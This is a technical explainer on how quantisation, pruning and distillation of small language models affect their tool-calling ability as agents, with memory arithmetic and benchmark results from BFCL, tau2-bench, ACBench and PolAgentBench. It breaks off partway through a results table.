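# How far small language models can be compressed and still use tools

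## What is compressed in a small model, and what does an agent need from it?

A small language model has at most about 10 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or one consumer graphics card. Frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, are far larger and run in data centres. Developers now use both as agents, meaning that a program lets the model call software tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, read the results and make further calls. To fit a model onto a small device, developers compress it, which damages some of these abilities more than others.

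Frontier systems are better agents, but not everyone can use one. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, points out that confidentiality rules in legal, medical and public-sector work often forbid sending documents to an outside service. Some machines also have no reliable connection. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *TinyLLM*, add network delay and the running cost of cloud computing. The savings from using a small model are less certain. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, say small models cut the cost of common agent calls by 10 to 30 times, but their table of costs per successful task contains "representative" values that readers are meant to replace with their own measurements.

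### Tokens, context and parameters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The sequence so far is called the context. An agent's context is the model's only record of the task, and it contains the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, everything the model has written and every tool result.

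The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model uses to turn the context into those probabilities. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. According to its model card, Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, each with a vector of 2,560 numbers, so the table of vectors takes up about 636 million of the model's roughly 4 billion parameters. Most of the rest are in 32 successive layers that transform the vectors.

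Compression changes a model's weights or removes some of them, which affects the text only by changing the next-token probabilities. If one token was much more likely than the rest, the compressed model usually still chooses it, but if two were close, it may choose the other one. That might only substitute a synonym in an essay, but in a tool call it might produce a different digit, a missing bracket or the name of another function.

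### The memory arithmetic for 4 billion parameters

A byte is 8 bits, so 4 billion weights take 8 GB at 16 bits each and 2 GB at 4 bits each. Real files are a little larger. The download page *Qwen3-4B-GGUF* lists three versions of Qwen3-4B, the predecessor of the model above, at 8.05 GB (16 bits), 4.28 GB (8 bits) and 2.5 GB (4 bits). The 4-bit version uses about 5 bits per weight because the format also stores scale factors and keeps some weights at higher precision. The device reads nearly all the weights for every token it generates, so a smaller model usually generates text faster.

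The weights are only part of the bill. In an attention layer, the model compares the newest token with every earlier one. To avoid recomputing the past each time, the software stores two vectors per earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its information onward. This store is the KV cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size for one sequence:

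cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for key and value, and the KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128 for Qwen3-4B. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 147,456 bytes per token. At 32,768 tokens, the longest native context Qwen lists for this model, it takes 4.8 GB, whether or not the weights are quantised.

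| Memory for Qwen3-4B | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 8.05 GB | 4.28 GB | 2.5 GB |
| With a 16-bit cache for 8,192 tokens | 9.3 GB | 5.5 GB | 3.7 GB |
| With a 16-bit cache for 32,768 tokens | 12.9 GB | 9.1 GB | 7.3 GB |

The configuration in the bottom right-hand cell would fit on a phone with 8 GB of memory only in theory, because the operating system and other applications share that memory and, as *KVSwap* (2025) notes, mobile systems strictly limit how much each application can use. Beyond about 17,000 tokens, the 4-bit model's cache is larger than the model itself.

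How much context an agent needs depends on the task. Prejzner's test tasks, short chains of weather queries, run in a window of 8,192 tokens. Qwen advises users of Qwen3.5-4B to keep room for at least 128,000 tokens, because the model reasons at length before it answers. A context of that length would need a cache of about 19 GB with Qwen3-4B's design. Qwen3.5-4B needs about 4.3 GB, since only 8 of its 32 layers use full attention and keep a growing cache. The other 24 keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, which takes about 50 MB per conversation according to *RIFT* (2026). The 4.3 GB cache is still well above the 2.5 GB that 4 billion weights take at 4 bits.

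### Four ways to a smaller model

Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Structured pruning removes whole layers, attention heads or channels from a trained model, which then needs more training to recover. Quantisation stores every weight in fewer bits and can do the same for the KV cache. A more efficient architecture replaces parts of the design that use the most memory or time, such as most of the attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B.

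Released models often combine these methods. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) describes a model that went through all four. Its parent is a hybrid with 9 billion parameters and only four attention layers among its 56. Pruning cut the model to 42 layers, keeping all four attention layers, and reduced the width of its vectors from 4,480 to 3,136 numbers. The smaller model then learned from the frozen parent over 63 billion tokens of short text and 150 billion tokens of longer text. NVIDIA trained it further, ending with conversations that call tools over several turns, and then quantised it to 8 and to 4 bits.

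On a small circuit board with 8 GB of memory, the 4-bit version generates 18 tokens a second, up to twice the rate of the parent. That is usable, though not fast. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a call, the user waits almost a minute, which can easily be longer than the network delay avoided by running locally.

NVIDIA reports that 4-bit quantisation did not lower the median benchmark score. Its model card compares the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions on instruction following, video games, hallucination and retrieval from long texts. None of these tests requires the model to call a tool, read the result and decide what to call next.

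### One run with three tool calls

A model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, puts the tool descriptions into the context, looks for a tool call in the model's output, runs the call, adds the result to the context and starts the model again. It also sets limits, such as the number of steps. The full record of a run, including the model's text, the calls and the results, is called a trajectory.

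One of Prejzner's weather tasks shows how this goes. The agent has to look up the weather in Helsinki, fetch a four-day forecast and give the average temperature of days 2 and 4 in Fahrenheit. The first call asks for the current weather. The second is this piece of structured text, in a notation called JSON:

```
{"action": "call_tool", "tool": "get_forecast",
 "arguments": {"city": "Helsinki", "days": 4}}
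```

The harness runs the function and returns the forecast, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
{"city": "Helsinki", "celsius": [2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5]}
```

The temperatures on days 2 and 4 average 3.0 °C. In a correct third call, the agent passes 3.0 to `convert_temperature`, which returns 37.4, and the agent reports that result.

Bielik-Minitron-7B, a Polish model that its developers pruned and distilled from an 11-billion-parameter parent, failed the task even with mild quantization to 8 bits per weight. Its first two calls were correct. In the third, it wrote `convert_temperature` in the "action" field, where `call_tool` belongs, and the harness rejected the call as an unknown action. The model made the same mistake with the other day's temperature, then stopped calling the tool, did the conversion in its own text and answered 36.

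That third call chose the right tool, but its text was malformed. Prejzner added a step to the harness that repairs exactly this error, and five of six such runs then passed. The six runs come from only three different prompts, so the rate itself means little. Still, some of what looks like a weakness of the model is a mismatch between the model and its harness.

In other runs in the same environment, the 7B model sometimes picked the wrong tool, including a `calculate_average` that does not exist. It also sent wrong arguments in valid calls, which a harness that checks only the format will not catch. In one run, it passed on an average of 35.6°F as if it were in Celsius and reported 96.08 degrees.

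A model can also misread a tool's results without causing an error. Prejzner tests this with a search for cities near Katowice. The list begins with Kraków, 80 km away, although Sosnowiec is only 15 km away. The model must get the forecast for the first city on the list. If it takes "first" to mean "nearest", it makes a valid call and gets a correct forecast for the wrong city.

An agent may also repeat a call. If it requests the Helsinki forecast again with the same arguments, it gets the same four numbers, because the output of these tools doesn't depend on time or chance. The repeated call makes the context longer but adds no new information, and the agent may well keep repeating it until the harness stops the run, after 4 to 10 steps in these tasks.

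The opposite failure is stopping too early. At 2 bits per weight, the 11-billion-parameter parent, which is slightly too large to count as a small model, often answered at the first step, stating temperatures without having called any tool.

### What the benchmarks measure

Three types of test supply most of the evidence on these failures, and they cover different parts of the list.

Single-call tests give the model a request and some function descriptions, then check its one response. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test of this kind. Its checker compares the function name and arguments in each call with the expected ones, without running the call. Some items need several calls at once, and in others no function fits and the model should abstain. These tests catch wrong tools, wrong arguments and malformed text,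 but they cannot catch a misread result or a repeated call because the model never receives a result.

Later versions of BFCL therefore added longer tasks, and a "BFCL score" can mean quite different things depending on the version and category. The multi-turn part has 200 tasks, typically of 3 to 10 turns (*RC-GRPO*, 2026). Some take place in a simulated Linux file system, where the agent might have to find a file before it can move it. Version 4 added web search and memory. According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a model can score close to the maximum on BFCL's basic single calls and still fail the multi-turn tasks.

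Haque and colleagues found this gap in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Five of their seven models scored above 65% on basic single calls, and five of the seven scored below 20% on multi-turn tasks. (Their tables assign some of the single-call scores to different models, so the overall range is more reliable than any one model's score.) Part of the gap arises because errors accumulate over many calls. If a model gets each call right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes about 60% of ten-call tasks. Neither assumption holds in practice, because one misread result can spoil all later calls and a good agent notices and corrects some mistakes.

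Simulated customer conversations test whether an agent can work with a person as well as with tools. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025; also written tau2-bench), a second language model plays the customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company. The agent has a database, about a dozen tools and a written company policy. In the telephone tasks, the customer has tools too. For example, a customer reports that mobile data does not work, the agent looks up the account and asks the customer to check the phone, and the customer finds airplane mode on and switches it off. The result depends only on whether the connection works at the end, not on how polite or clumsy the agent was.

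The simulated customer is a source of noise. Barres and colleagues found simulator errors in 40% of the shop conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12%. In the telephone domain, the figures were 16% and 6%. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, so one task moves its score by two points. A difference of a few points between a model and its compressed version means little without repeated runs.

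Long tasks in a terminal, a web browser or a whole desktop come closest to everyday use. The agent may need dozens of steps, and it passes if the files or settings end up as the task requires. Repeated calls and unrecovered errors can do the most damage in these tasks, and the KV cache grows the most.

Whether model size seems to matter can depend on the type of test. On Qwen's model card, the 4-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 score nearly the same on τ²-bench, at 79.9 and 79.1. The larger model leads by 66.1 to 50.3 on version 4 of BFCL, and by 41.8 to 35.6 on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a computer desktop.

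## At how many bits per weight does tool use break?

In the files that many people download to run models on their own machines, tool use breaks between the versions labelled 3-bit and 2-bit. Prejzner found this in all three models tested on the weather tasks. Most studies find little or no loss at 4 bits. However, the labels are approximate, and some rounding methods keep tool calls working at 2 bits. There is also little direct evidence on models below 4 billion parameters.

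### Rounding a group of weights

Post-training quantisation replaces the weights of a finished model with coarser numbers, without training the model again. The software divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 to 128. Within each group, it places 2^b evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest weight, where b is the number of bits, and moves every weight to the nearest level:

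scale = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1)

level = round((weight − smallest) / scale)

restored weight = smallest + level × scale

The file then holds one level number per weight, plus the scale and the smallest value for the group. (The version of the formula in Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, divides by 2^(b−1) − 1, which would leave half of the levels unused.)

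Suppose a group consists of the six weights in the left column below. At 4 bits there are 16 levels, so the scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. The weight 0.11 lies 8.2 steps above the smallest weight, so it rounds to level 8, which dequantizes to 0.10.

| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.300 | −0.30 | −0.300 | −0.30 |
| −0.12 | −0.121 | −0.10 | −0.086 | −0.05 |
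| −0.03 | −0.029 | −0.05 | 0.021 | −0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.021 | −0.05 |
| 0.11 | 0.109 | 0.10 | 0.129 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.45 |
| **Scale** | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.107 | 0.25 |
| **Average error** | 0.0006 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.045 |

At 4 bits, the weights still resemble the originals. At 3 bits, the weight −0.03 becomes positive. At 2 bits, three different weights become the same number, and the average error is larger than the smallest weights.

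The one large weight, 0.45, causes much of the harm. Without it, the 2-bit scale would be 0.14 instead of 0.25. In smaller groups, an unusual weight affects fewer neighbours, but every group needs its own scale and offset, which take up space. *BPDQ* (2026) lists the true sizes of some common formats: 4.31 bits per weight for a nominal 4-bit format with groups of 64, 3.59 for a 3-bit format with groups of 32, and 2.56 for a 2-bit format with groups of 32.

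### What GPTQ, AWQ and the k-quants add

Plain rounding treats every error as equally harmful. GPTQ and AWQ, the two methods researchers test most often, run sample text through the model to find which errors matter.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time. After each step, it adjusts the remaining weights so that the layer's output on the sample text changes as little as possible. AWQ identifies the layer's inputs that tend to be large, because errors in the weights multiplied by these inputs affect the output most. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor. This keeps the product the same apart from rounding error, which now has less effect on the output.

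The k-quants are quantisation formats from llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, and are stored in GGUF files. They group blocks of 16 or 32 weights into superblocks of 256 weights and save space by quantising the blocks' scales as well. Each name gives the nominal number of bits and the variant. For example, Q4_K_M is a 4-bit k-quant of the "medium" variant, which keeps some of the more sensitive matrices at higher precision.

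These labels understate the size. The downloadable files of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B average about 4.9 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, 4.0 for Q3_K_M and 3.2 for Q2_K. A "2-bit" k-quant is therefore considerably larger than a 2-bit GPTQ file.

### Agent tests at 4 bits

Dong and colleagues built ACBench, the first benchmark of what compression does to the abilities of agents. It covers 15 models, most of them between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and 12 tasks in four groups:

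- **Tool use.** The model works through 553 requests that need 5.8 tool calls on average. The test scores skills such as planning, choosing a tool and understanding its result separately.
- **Workflow generation.** The model writes a plan as a graph of steps, which the test compares with a reference plan.
- **Long context.** The model answers questions about long documents, finds a fact hidden in up to 40,000 tokens, or writes one very long response.
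- **Real-world applications.** The agent acts over many rounds in text adventures, planning puzzles, a simulated science laboratory and two sets of tool tasks.

According to Dong and colleagues, 4-bit quantisation lowers performance by 1 to 3% in tool use and workflow generation, and by 10 to 15% in real-world applications. Their detailed results support the 1 to 3% figure reasonably well. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0 on tool use at 16 bits, 70.1 with AWQ and 71.0 with GPTQ. InternLM2.5-7B scored 72.2 at 16 bits, 68.6 with AWQ and 71.8 with GPTQ.

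The larger loss is hard to find in the tables. Averaged over the five real-world environments, Qwen2.5-7B made 26.5% of the possible progress at 16 bits, 26.6% with AWQ and 24.0% with GPTQ. For InternLM2.5-7B, the averages were 17.0%, 16.1% and 17.8%. Results in single environments changed widely in both directions. With AWQ, Qwen's progress fell from 27% to 17% in the science laboratory and rose from 8% to 20% in the text adventures. In one of the two sets of tool tasks, the 16-bit model completed 11 of 60 tasks, the AWQ version 15 and the GPTQ version 9. Compression may well harm real work more than single steps, but these numbers are too noisy to show it.

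The results do not show a simple rule that smaller models suffer more from compression. Between 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its average score over all workflows (0.63 and 0.64), while the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Qwen2.5-3B reportedly lost up to half of its performance on household tasks and multi-step questions, but readers cannot check this because the table has no 16-bit score for the model. Between 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ, its scores on those two workflows barely moved, from 0.36 to 0.34 and from 0.40 to 0.38. Its score on online shopping fell by more than half, from 0.68 with 8-bit GPTQ to 0.28 with 4-bit AWQ.

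The tool-use test asks for many of its answers in both JSON and plain text. Dong and colleagues conclude that compression harms JSON more, which would matter for agents because most harnesses expect JSON. But the penalty depends on the model, at least for quantisation. In InternLM2.5-7B, GPTQ lowered the JSON scores for reasoning, retrieval and understanding by 6.5 to 9.5 points, while the plain-text scores fell by less than a point or rose. In Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ raised all five JSON scores and lowered four of the five plain-text scores.

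ACBench also tests pruning that removes half of the individual weights, rather than whole layers or channels, without retraining the models afterwards. The simplest method, which deletes the weights closest to zero, left Qwen2.5-7B with a tool-use score of 7.3. The model scored 62.3 with Wanda, which also considers the size of the inputs, and 62.2 with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights. When the methods had to remove exactly two of every four weights, a pattern that some chips can exploit, the score dropped to 53.1 with Wanda and 44.6 with SparseGPT. Pruning also made JSON output worse, even in Qwen. Quantisation to 4 bits saves more memory than deleting half the weights and did less harm.

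**Long contexts.** The GPTQ and AWQ versions performed close to the originals when searching for a hidden fact, though all compressed models reached a limit at about 32,000 tokens. Compression hurt writing more. When Qwen2.5-7B answered a long series of school maths problems in a single response, its score fell from 61.3% to 52.7% with AWQ and to 47.5% with GPTQ. Dong and colleagues also report that compressed 3B models fell from 61% to 11% on this test, but the 61% appears to be the uncompressed 7B model's score.

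Some of the document results cannot be valid measures of the effect of quantisation. Uncompressed InternLM2.5-7B scored 0 on questions about stories, while its AWQ version scored 25. On questions that combine several documents, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 46.8 to 1.3 with AWQ, but two uncompressed models of similar size, MiniCPM-4B and Phi-3.5, scored 1.1 and 0.9. A fault in the test setup could explain both patterns.

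A more recent test of complete agents also indicates that 4 bits is usually safe. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compares three sizes of Qwen3.5 at 16 and 4 bits and finds no measurable difference in their performance as agents. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 1.3 points. However, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that a model can make more faulty calls along the way without its score changing.

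### PolAgentBench, from 8 bits down to 2

Dong and colleagues did not run their agent tasks below 4 bits, so they could not find a breaking point. Prejzner's PolAgentBench, published in September 2026, tests models down to 2 bits. The model has five tools, which it can use to check the current weather, get a forecast, send an alert, convert temperatures and list nearby cities. The tools read from a fixed table of 52 cities, so differences between runs come only from the model and the software that runs it.

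The requests are mostly in Polish, and the tool names are in English. The model has to turn "w Katowicach" ("in Katowice") into "Katowice" and the inflected number word "osiemdziesięciu" into 80. The main suite has 67 tasks: 15 short probes for particular mistakes, 40 chains of two to six tool calls, and 12 arithmetic tasks.

Prejzner tested Bielik-11B, its pruned and distilled 7B version, and PLLuM-8B, a Polish adaptation of Llama-3.1-8B. Only the 7B and 8B models count as small. The table shows the share of the 67 tasks that each model passed without the harness's repair step.

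| Model | 8 bits (Q8_0) | 6 bits (Q6_K) | 5 bits (Q5_K_M) | 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 3 bits (Q3_K_M) | 2 bits (Q2_K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.537 | 0.716 | 0.045 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.149 |
| PLLuM-8B | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.015 |

The drop from 3 bits to 2 is far larger than chance would produce. Bielik-11B passed 46 tasks at 3 bits that it failed at 2 bits, and passed only one at 2 bits that it failed at 3. For the 7B model the counts are 21 and 0, and for PLLuM 14 and 0. Some of the 67 tasks are near-copies of others, but the drop remains when Prejzner leaves them out. PLLuM has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B, so it collapses between about 4.0 and 3.2 stored bits per weight.

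Above the drop, the models did not get steadily worse with fewer bits. The differences between the 7B model's scores from 8 to 3 bits are all within the noise. Bielik-11B did worse at 4 bits than at 3, but this dip is not significant after removing the near-copies and correcting for the number of comparisons. PLLuM was weak at every precision and had failed an entry check that Prejzner set in advance, so its scores are of little use except to locate the drop.

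*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) suggests why the damage might come suddenly. In a test of factual recall, 4-bit quantisation lowered the correct answer's rank among candidate tokens but usually left it in the top five. At 2 bits, its rank fell into the thousands, and the models produced common words such as "the". Prejzner's 2-bit models had not broken down that far, since 50 of Bielik-11B's 64 failed runs still contained a final answer in the correct format.

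### Three models, three ways to fail

In 37 of those 64 runs, Bielik-11B answered at the first step without calling any tool. The model's instructions contained a sample answer, "It is 7.5°C in Kraków and raining", and 18 of the 37 answers followed its pattern, so a user would see a fluent weather report based on no retrieved data. Fifteen of those 18 kept the 7.5 degrees.

The 7B model's median failed run at 2 bits took four steps and 9,139 tokens, counting the context again at every step, compared with one step and about 1,500 tokens for its parent. At 3 bits, the median failed run took 26,833 tokens, and 27 of 36 failed runs used every step allowed. On a phone, such a run would use a lot of time and battery without producing an answer, even though the model's pass rate at 3 bits looks normal.

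At 8 bits, the 7B model's main fault was misplacing the tool name, as in the Helsinki example. This usually happened when a third different tool entered the chain. That tool was mostly the temperature converter, so the trigger could be either the length of the chain or something about the converter.

With the harness's repair step switched on, this model passes 38 tasks at 8 and 6 bits, 40 at 5 and 4 bits, 31 at 3 bits and 12 at 2 bits. Its decline then seems to start at 3 bits instead of 2, because the repair no longer helps there. Someone who uses a harness with a repair step may therefore lose more from a 3-bit file than the main table suggests.

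At every precision, PLLuM mostly wrote valid calls but chose the wrong ones or gave wrong values. Even if every failure involving a formatting error counted as a pass, it would score only 0.478 at 8 bits.

### The arithmetic ladder and the order trap

Prejzner also tested whether models handle a calculation better when they can split it across several tool calls. Every version of a task has the same answer, the average of two temperatures in Fahrenheit, but the versions require zero, one, two or four calls. One of the four-call versions includes the order trap from the Katowice example, where the model must use the first city on a list even though another is nearer.

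| Calls required | 11B, 8-bit | 11B, 4-bit | 11B, 3-bit | 7B, 8-bit | 7B, 4-bit | 7B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| One | 1/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 |
| Two | 4/10 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 |
| Four | 2/10 (9/10) | 0/10 (4/10) | 7/10 | 0/10 (7/10) | 1/10 (3/10) | 0/10 |
| Four, with order trap | 6/6 | 0/6 | 5/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 |

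The figures in brackets also include runs that reached the right number but broke a format rule, such as by returning 46.4 as a number instead of text. For the 7B model, these figures are an upper limit because they also include runs with an extra conversion that would have been wrong if the harness had accepted it. At 2 bits, both models scored zero throughout.

The zeros in the first row are partly due to the checker failing any run that used a tool, a rule the prompt did not mention. When Prejzner added the rule to the prompt, the 7B model still called tools, but Bielik-11B at 8 bits stopped calling them and passed one task out of ten. In eight of the ten runs, the 11B model averaged all four temperatures it was given instead of the two the task required.

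With four calls, both models usually found the right number at 8 bits. This suggests that a harness should offer explicit tools for steps such as unit conversion and should correct simple format errors. The order trap separated the two models completely at 8 bits, so pruning and distillation may have weakened the child's ability to take a tool's output literally.

But these samples are tiny. The six trap tasks use only three different routes, the ten tasks without tools contain only eight different inputs, and none of Prejzner's twelve comparisons against the no-tool tasks is significant after correction for multiple testing. The 3-bit model had perfect scores with one and two calls, where the 8-bit model managed one and four, which is a reason not to read much into any single cell.

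### Could the shared threshold be an accident?

Prejzner concludes that where the drop occurs depends on the quantisation rather than the model, but three models may not be enough to establish this.

The first is that all three models specialise in Polish, and quantisation could harm Polish sooner than English. PolAgentBench offers a partial check, because 18 of its 40 chains have English prompts. Bielik-11B passed 13 of these 18 at 3 bits and none at 2 bits, while the 7B model went from six to one. So the drop does not depend on Polish prompts, though it could still depend on the models' specialisation in Polish.

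Chance is a more serious worry, because the main results come from one run per task, with the software always choosing the most likely token. Prejzner repeated the test of Bielik-11B with some randomness in that choice, using three random seeds. The model passed 8, 49 and 48 tasks with the three seeds at 8 bits, and 13, 43 and 51 at 3 bits. One seed therefore lowered the score almost as much as the 2-bit format did, and most of the added failures were in runs with malformed calls. Still, random collapses would be unlikely to occur in all three models at 2 bits but in none of the fifteen combinations of model and higher-bit format.

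Scoring errors also moved the threshold in this study. An early version of the benchmark had correct answers with awkward decimals, such as 7.76, so a model that rounded an intermediate result got a slightly wrong answer and failed. In those data, a statistically significant drop appeared between 4 and 3 bits. Prejzner then rebuilt the tasks so that rounding no longer affected the result, and the drop moved to its present place.

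The rule for checking answers can greatly change the measured gap between two compressed versions of a model. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) tests llama.cpp formats of Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems. If the checker accepts the right number in any wording, the Q4_K_M file scores 77.4% and a 5-bit file scores 79.1%. If it requires the expected wording, the scores fall to 14.5% and 37.7%.

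Two limits of Prejzner's results turn out to be important. The models tested are 7B and 8B, so the results don't show what happens in much smaller ones either, and all the low-bit files are k-quants.

### English tests and other rounding methods

Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested k-quant versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 8- and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on English tasks. The agent must look up an order, its customer and a discount, then calculate a price. One tool fails once during the task, but repeating the call would succeed. Hu tried five versions of the instructions.

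Neither 8 nor 4 bits was consistently better. On identical tasks, the 4-bit Qwen's recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher than the 8-bit version's under one set of instructions and 35 points lower under another. The 3-bit Llama's recovery rate varied widely, from 0 to 85%, compared with 73 to 100% at 4 bits, though the two versions were not always tested on the same tasks. This is consistent with 3-bit files working but being close to the point where tool use breaks. Here too, the scoring rule could reverse a result. Under one prompt, the 8-bit Llama scored 28 points higher than the 4-bit version when the harness accepted an expression such as 200.0 * 0.5 as an answer, and 15 points lower when the harness required a plain number.

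Lei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *E8-QAT*, tested function calling at 2 bits with several methods. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token, so it is not a small model by the definition used here. These are its scores on BFCL and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, without any training after quantisation:

| Method | BFCL | LiveCodeBench |
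|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Plain rounding, 2 bits | 53.9 | 20.4 |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 55.9 | 20.4 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 75.1 | 52.3 |
| E8-PTQ, 2 bits | 76.1 | 55.7 |

The two best methods round several weights together. At 2 bits each, eight weights share 16 bits, which can encode 65,536 combinations. Rounding each weight separately puts these combinations on a regular grid, and many of them fall in corners where weights seldom lie. AQLM learns a list of useful combinations from the model, while E8-PTQ uses a fixed geometric pattern that covers the same region more efficiently. With either method, compressing to 2 bits did almost no damage to function calling.

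The threshold therefore depends on the method as well as the number of bits. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) supports this with six models and ten tasks that do not involve tools. At 2 bits, every GPTQ and AWQ version collapsed, while every AQLM version still worked. Models can also break at 3 bits. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the average score on tasks where the model writes out its answer fell from 65.9 at 4 bits to 3.5 at 3 bits with a method called SpinQuant.

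In Lei and colleagues' tests, the model compressed with AQLM could still call functions but lost more than a third of its programming score. *Beyond 4 bits* reports a similar split at 2 bits, where the conventional small and medium-sized models it tests keep 78 to 96% of their scores on multiple-choice questions but only 21 to 51% when they have to write the solution. A long chain of tool calls requires more writing than a single call, so it may fail at a precision where the model still scores well on BFCL. Training a model at low precision can recover much of the loss, but it takes far more computing than rounding a finished model.

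### Models below 4 billion parameters

Tool-use tests of models this small at 3 or 2 bits are hard to find. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) measures tool calling in models below 2 billion parameters but leaves quantised versions to future work. The available evidence comes from tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

At 4 bits, the smallest models already lose more than larger ones. *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models* (Rahimov, 2026) compared seven models of 1 to 4 billion parameters at 16 and 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B lost 2% of its score on following instructions and 9% on programming, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 12% and 23%. These are single runs with one simple 4-bit format, and better methods may do less damage. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model lost only 1.4 points at 4 bits with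 the best method, but the losses at 3 bits were large enough that the paper calls that precision risky.

Below 4 bits, scores depend heavily on the quantization method. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-1.7B over nine benchmarks, from *Right On Q* (2026), and for Qwen3-4B over three benchmarks, from *GSQ* (2026). The two sets of scores are not comparable.

| Model | Method | 16 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
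|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPTQ | 67.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AutoRound | 67.6 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard k-quants | not given | 55.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSQ k-quants | not given | 57.8 | 48.3 |

AutoRound and GSQ both search for a better assignment of weights to levels than rounding each weight to the nearest one. With k-quants, Qwen3-4B shows a clear drop at the same number of bits per weight as in PolAgentBench, but a smaller one. GSQ removes more than half of that drop without changing the file format. GPTQ already breaks Qwen3-1.7B at 3 bits.

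Accuracy drops steeply between 3 and 2 bits, but not all at once. *Any-Rate* (2026) includes results for Qwen2.5-3B at 2.5 bits. On school maths problems, the model scored 4% at 2 bits and 25% at 2.5 bits, and three other methods reached 35 to 41% at 3 bits.

For a model of about 4 billion parameters, a 4-bit file is a safe first choice, and a good 3-bit file is worth testing if memory is short. Below 2 billion parameters, even 3 bits is doubtful. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that k-quants below 4 bits make models of this size lose word meanings while their text remains fluent, and that some available 2-bit files do not work at all. Instruction following, which every tool call requires, also suffers. Quantizing Qwen3-1.7B to 3 bits with GPTQ cut its instruction-following score from 71 to 32.

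## Why can a quantised agent score the same while making more errors?

A benchmark score usually records only whether the agent completed its task. An agent can often retry after a failed call, so extra errors do not always lower the score. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues measured both errors and scores on τ²-bench, the benchmark with simulated customers. In one model, 4-bit quantisation doubled the share of calls that went to tools the agent did not have, while the score stayed almost the same.

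### Ten comparisons on τ²-bench

Jang and colleagues tested four Gemma and Qwen models in two domains, a shop and a telephone company, and two more Qwen models in the telephone domain only. Each domain has 114 tasks, and each model attempted every task four times at each precision, for 456 runs per domain. The agent's weights were stored at 16, 8 or 4 bits, while its KV cache and the simulated customer stayed at 16 bits.

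The table shows the final scores and, for each domain, the most common type of failed call as a percentage of all the agent's calls. In the shop tasks, the most common failure was looking up a customer who was not in the database. In the telephone tasks, it was calling a tool that was not on the agent's list.

| Domain | Model | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits | Failed calls, 16 bits | Failed calls, 4 bits |
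|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Gemma-4-31B | 47.5 | 52.1 | 1.78% | 2.19% |
| Shop | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 51.8 | 47.6 | 4.18% | 5.65% |
| Shop | Qwen-3.6-27B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 1.70% | 1.58% |
| Shop | Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 59.9 | 60.4 | 1.75% | 1.69% |
| Telephone | Gemma-4-31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.51% | 38.26% |
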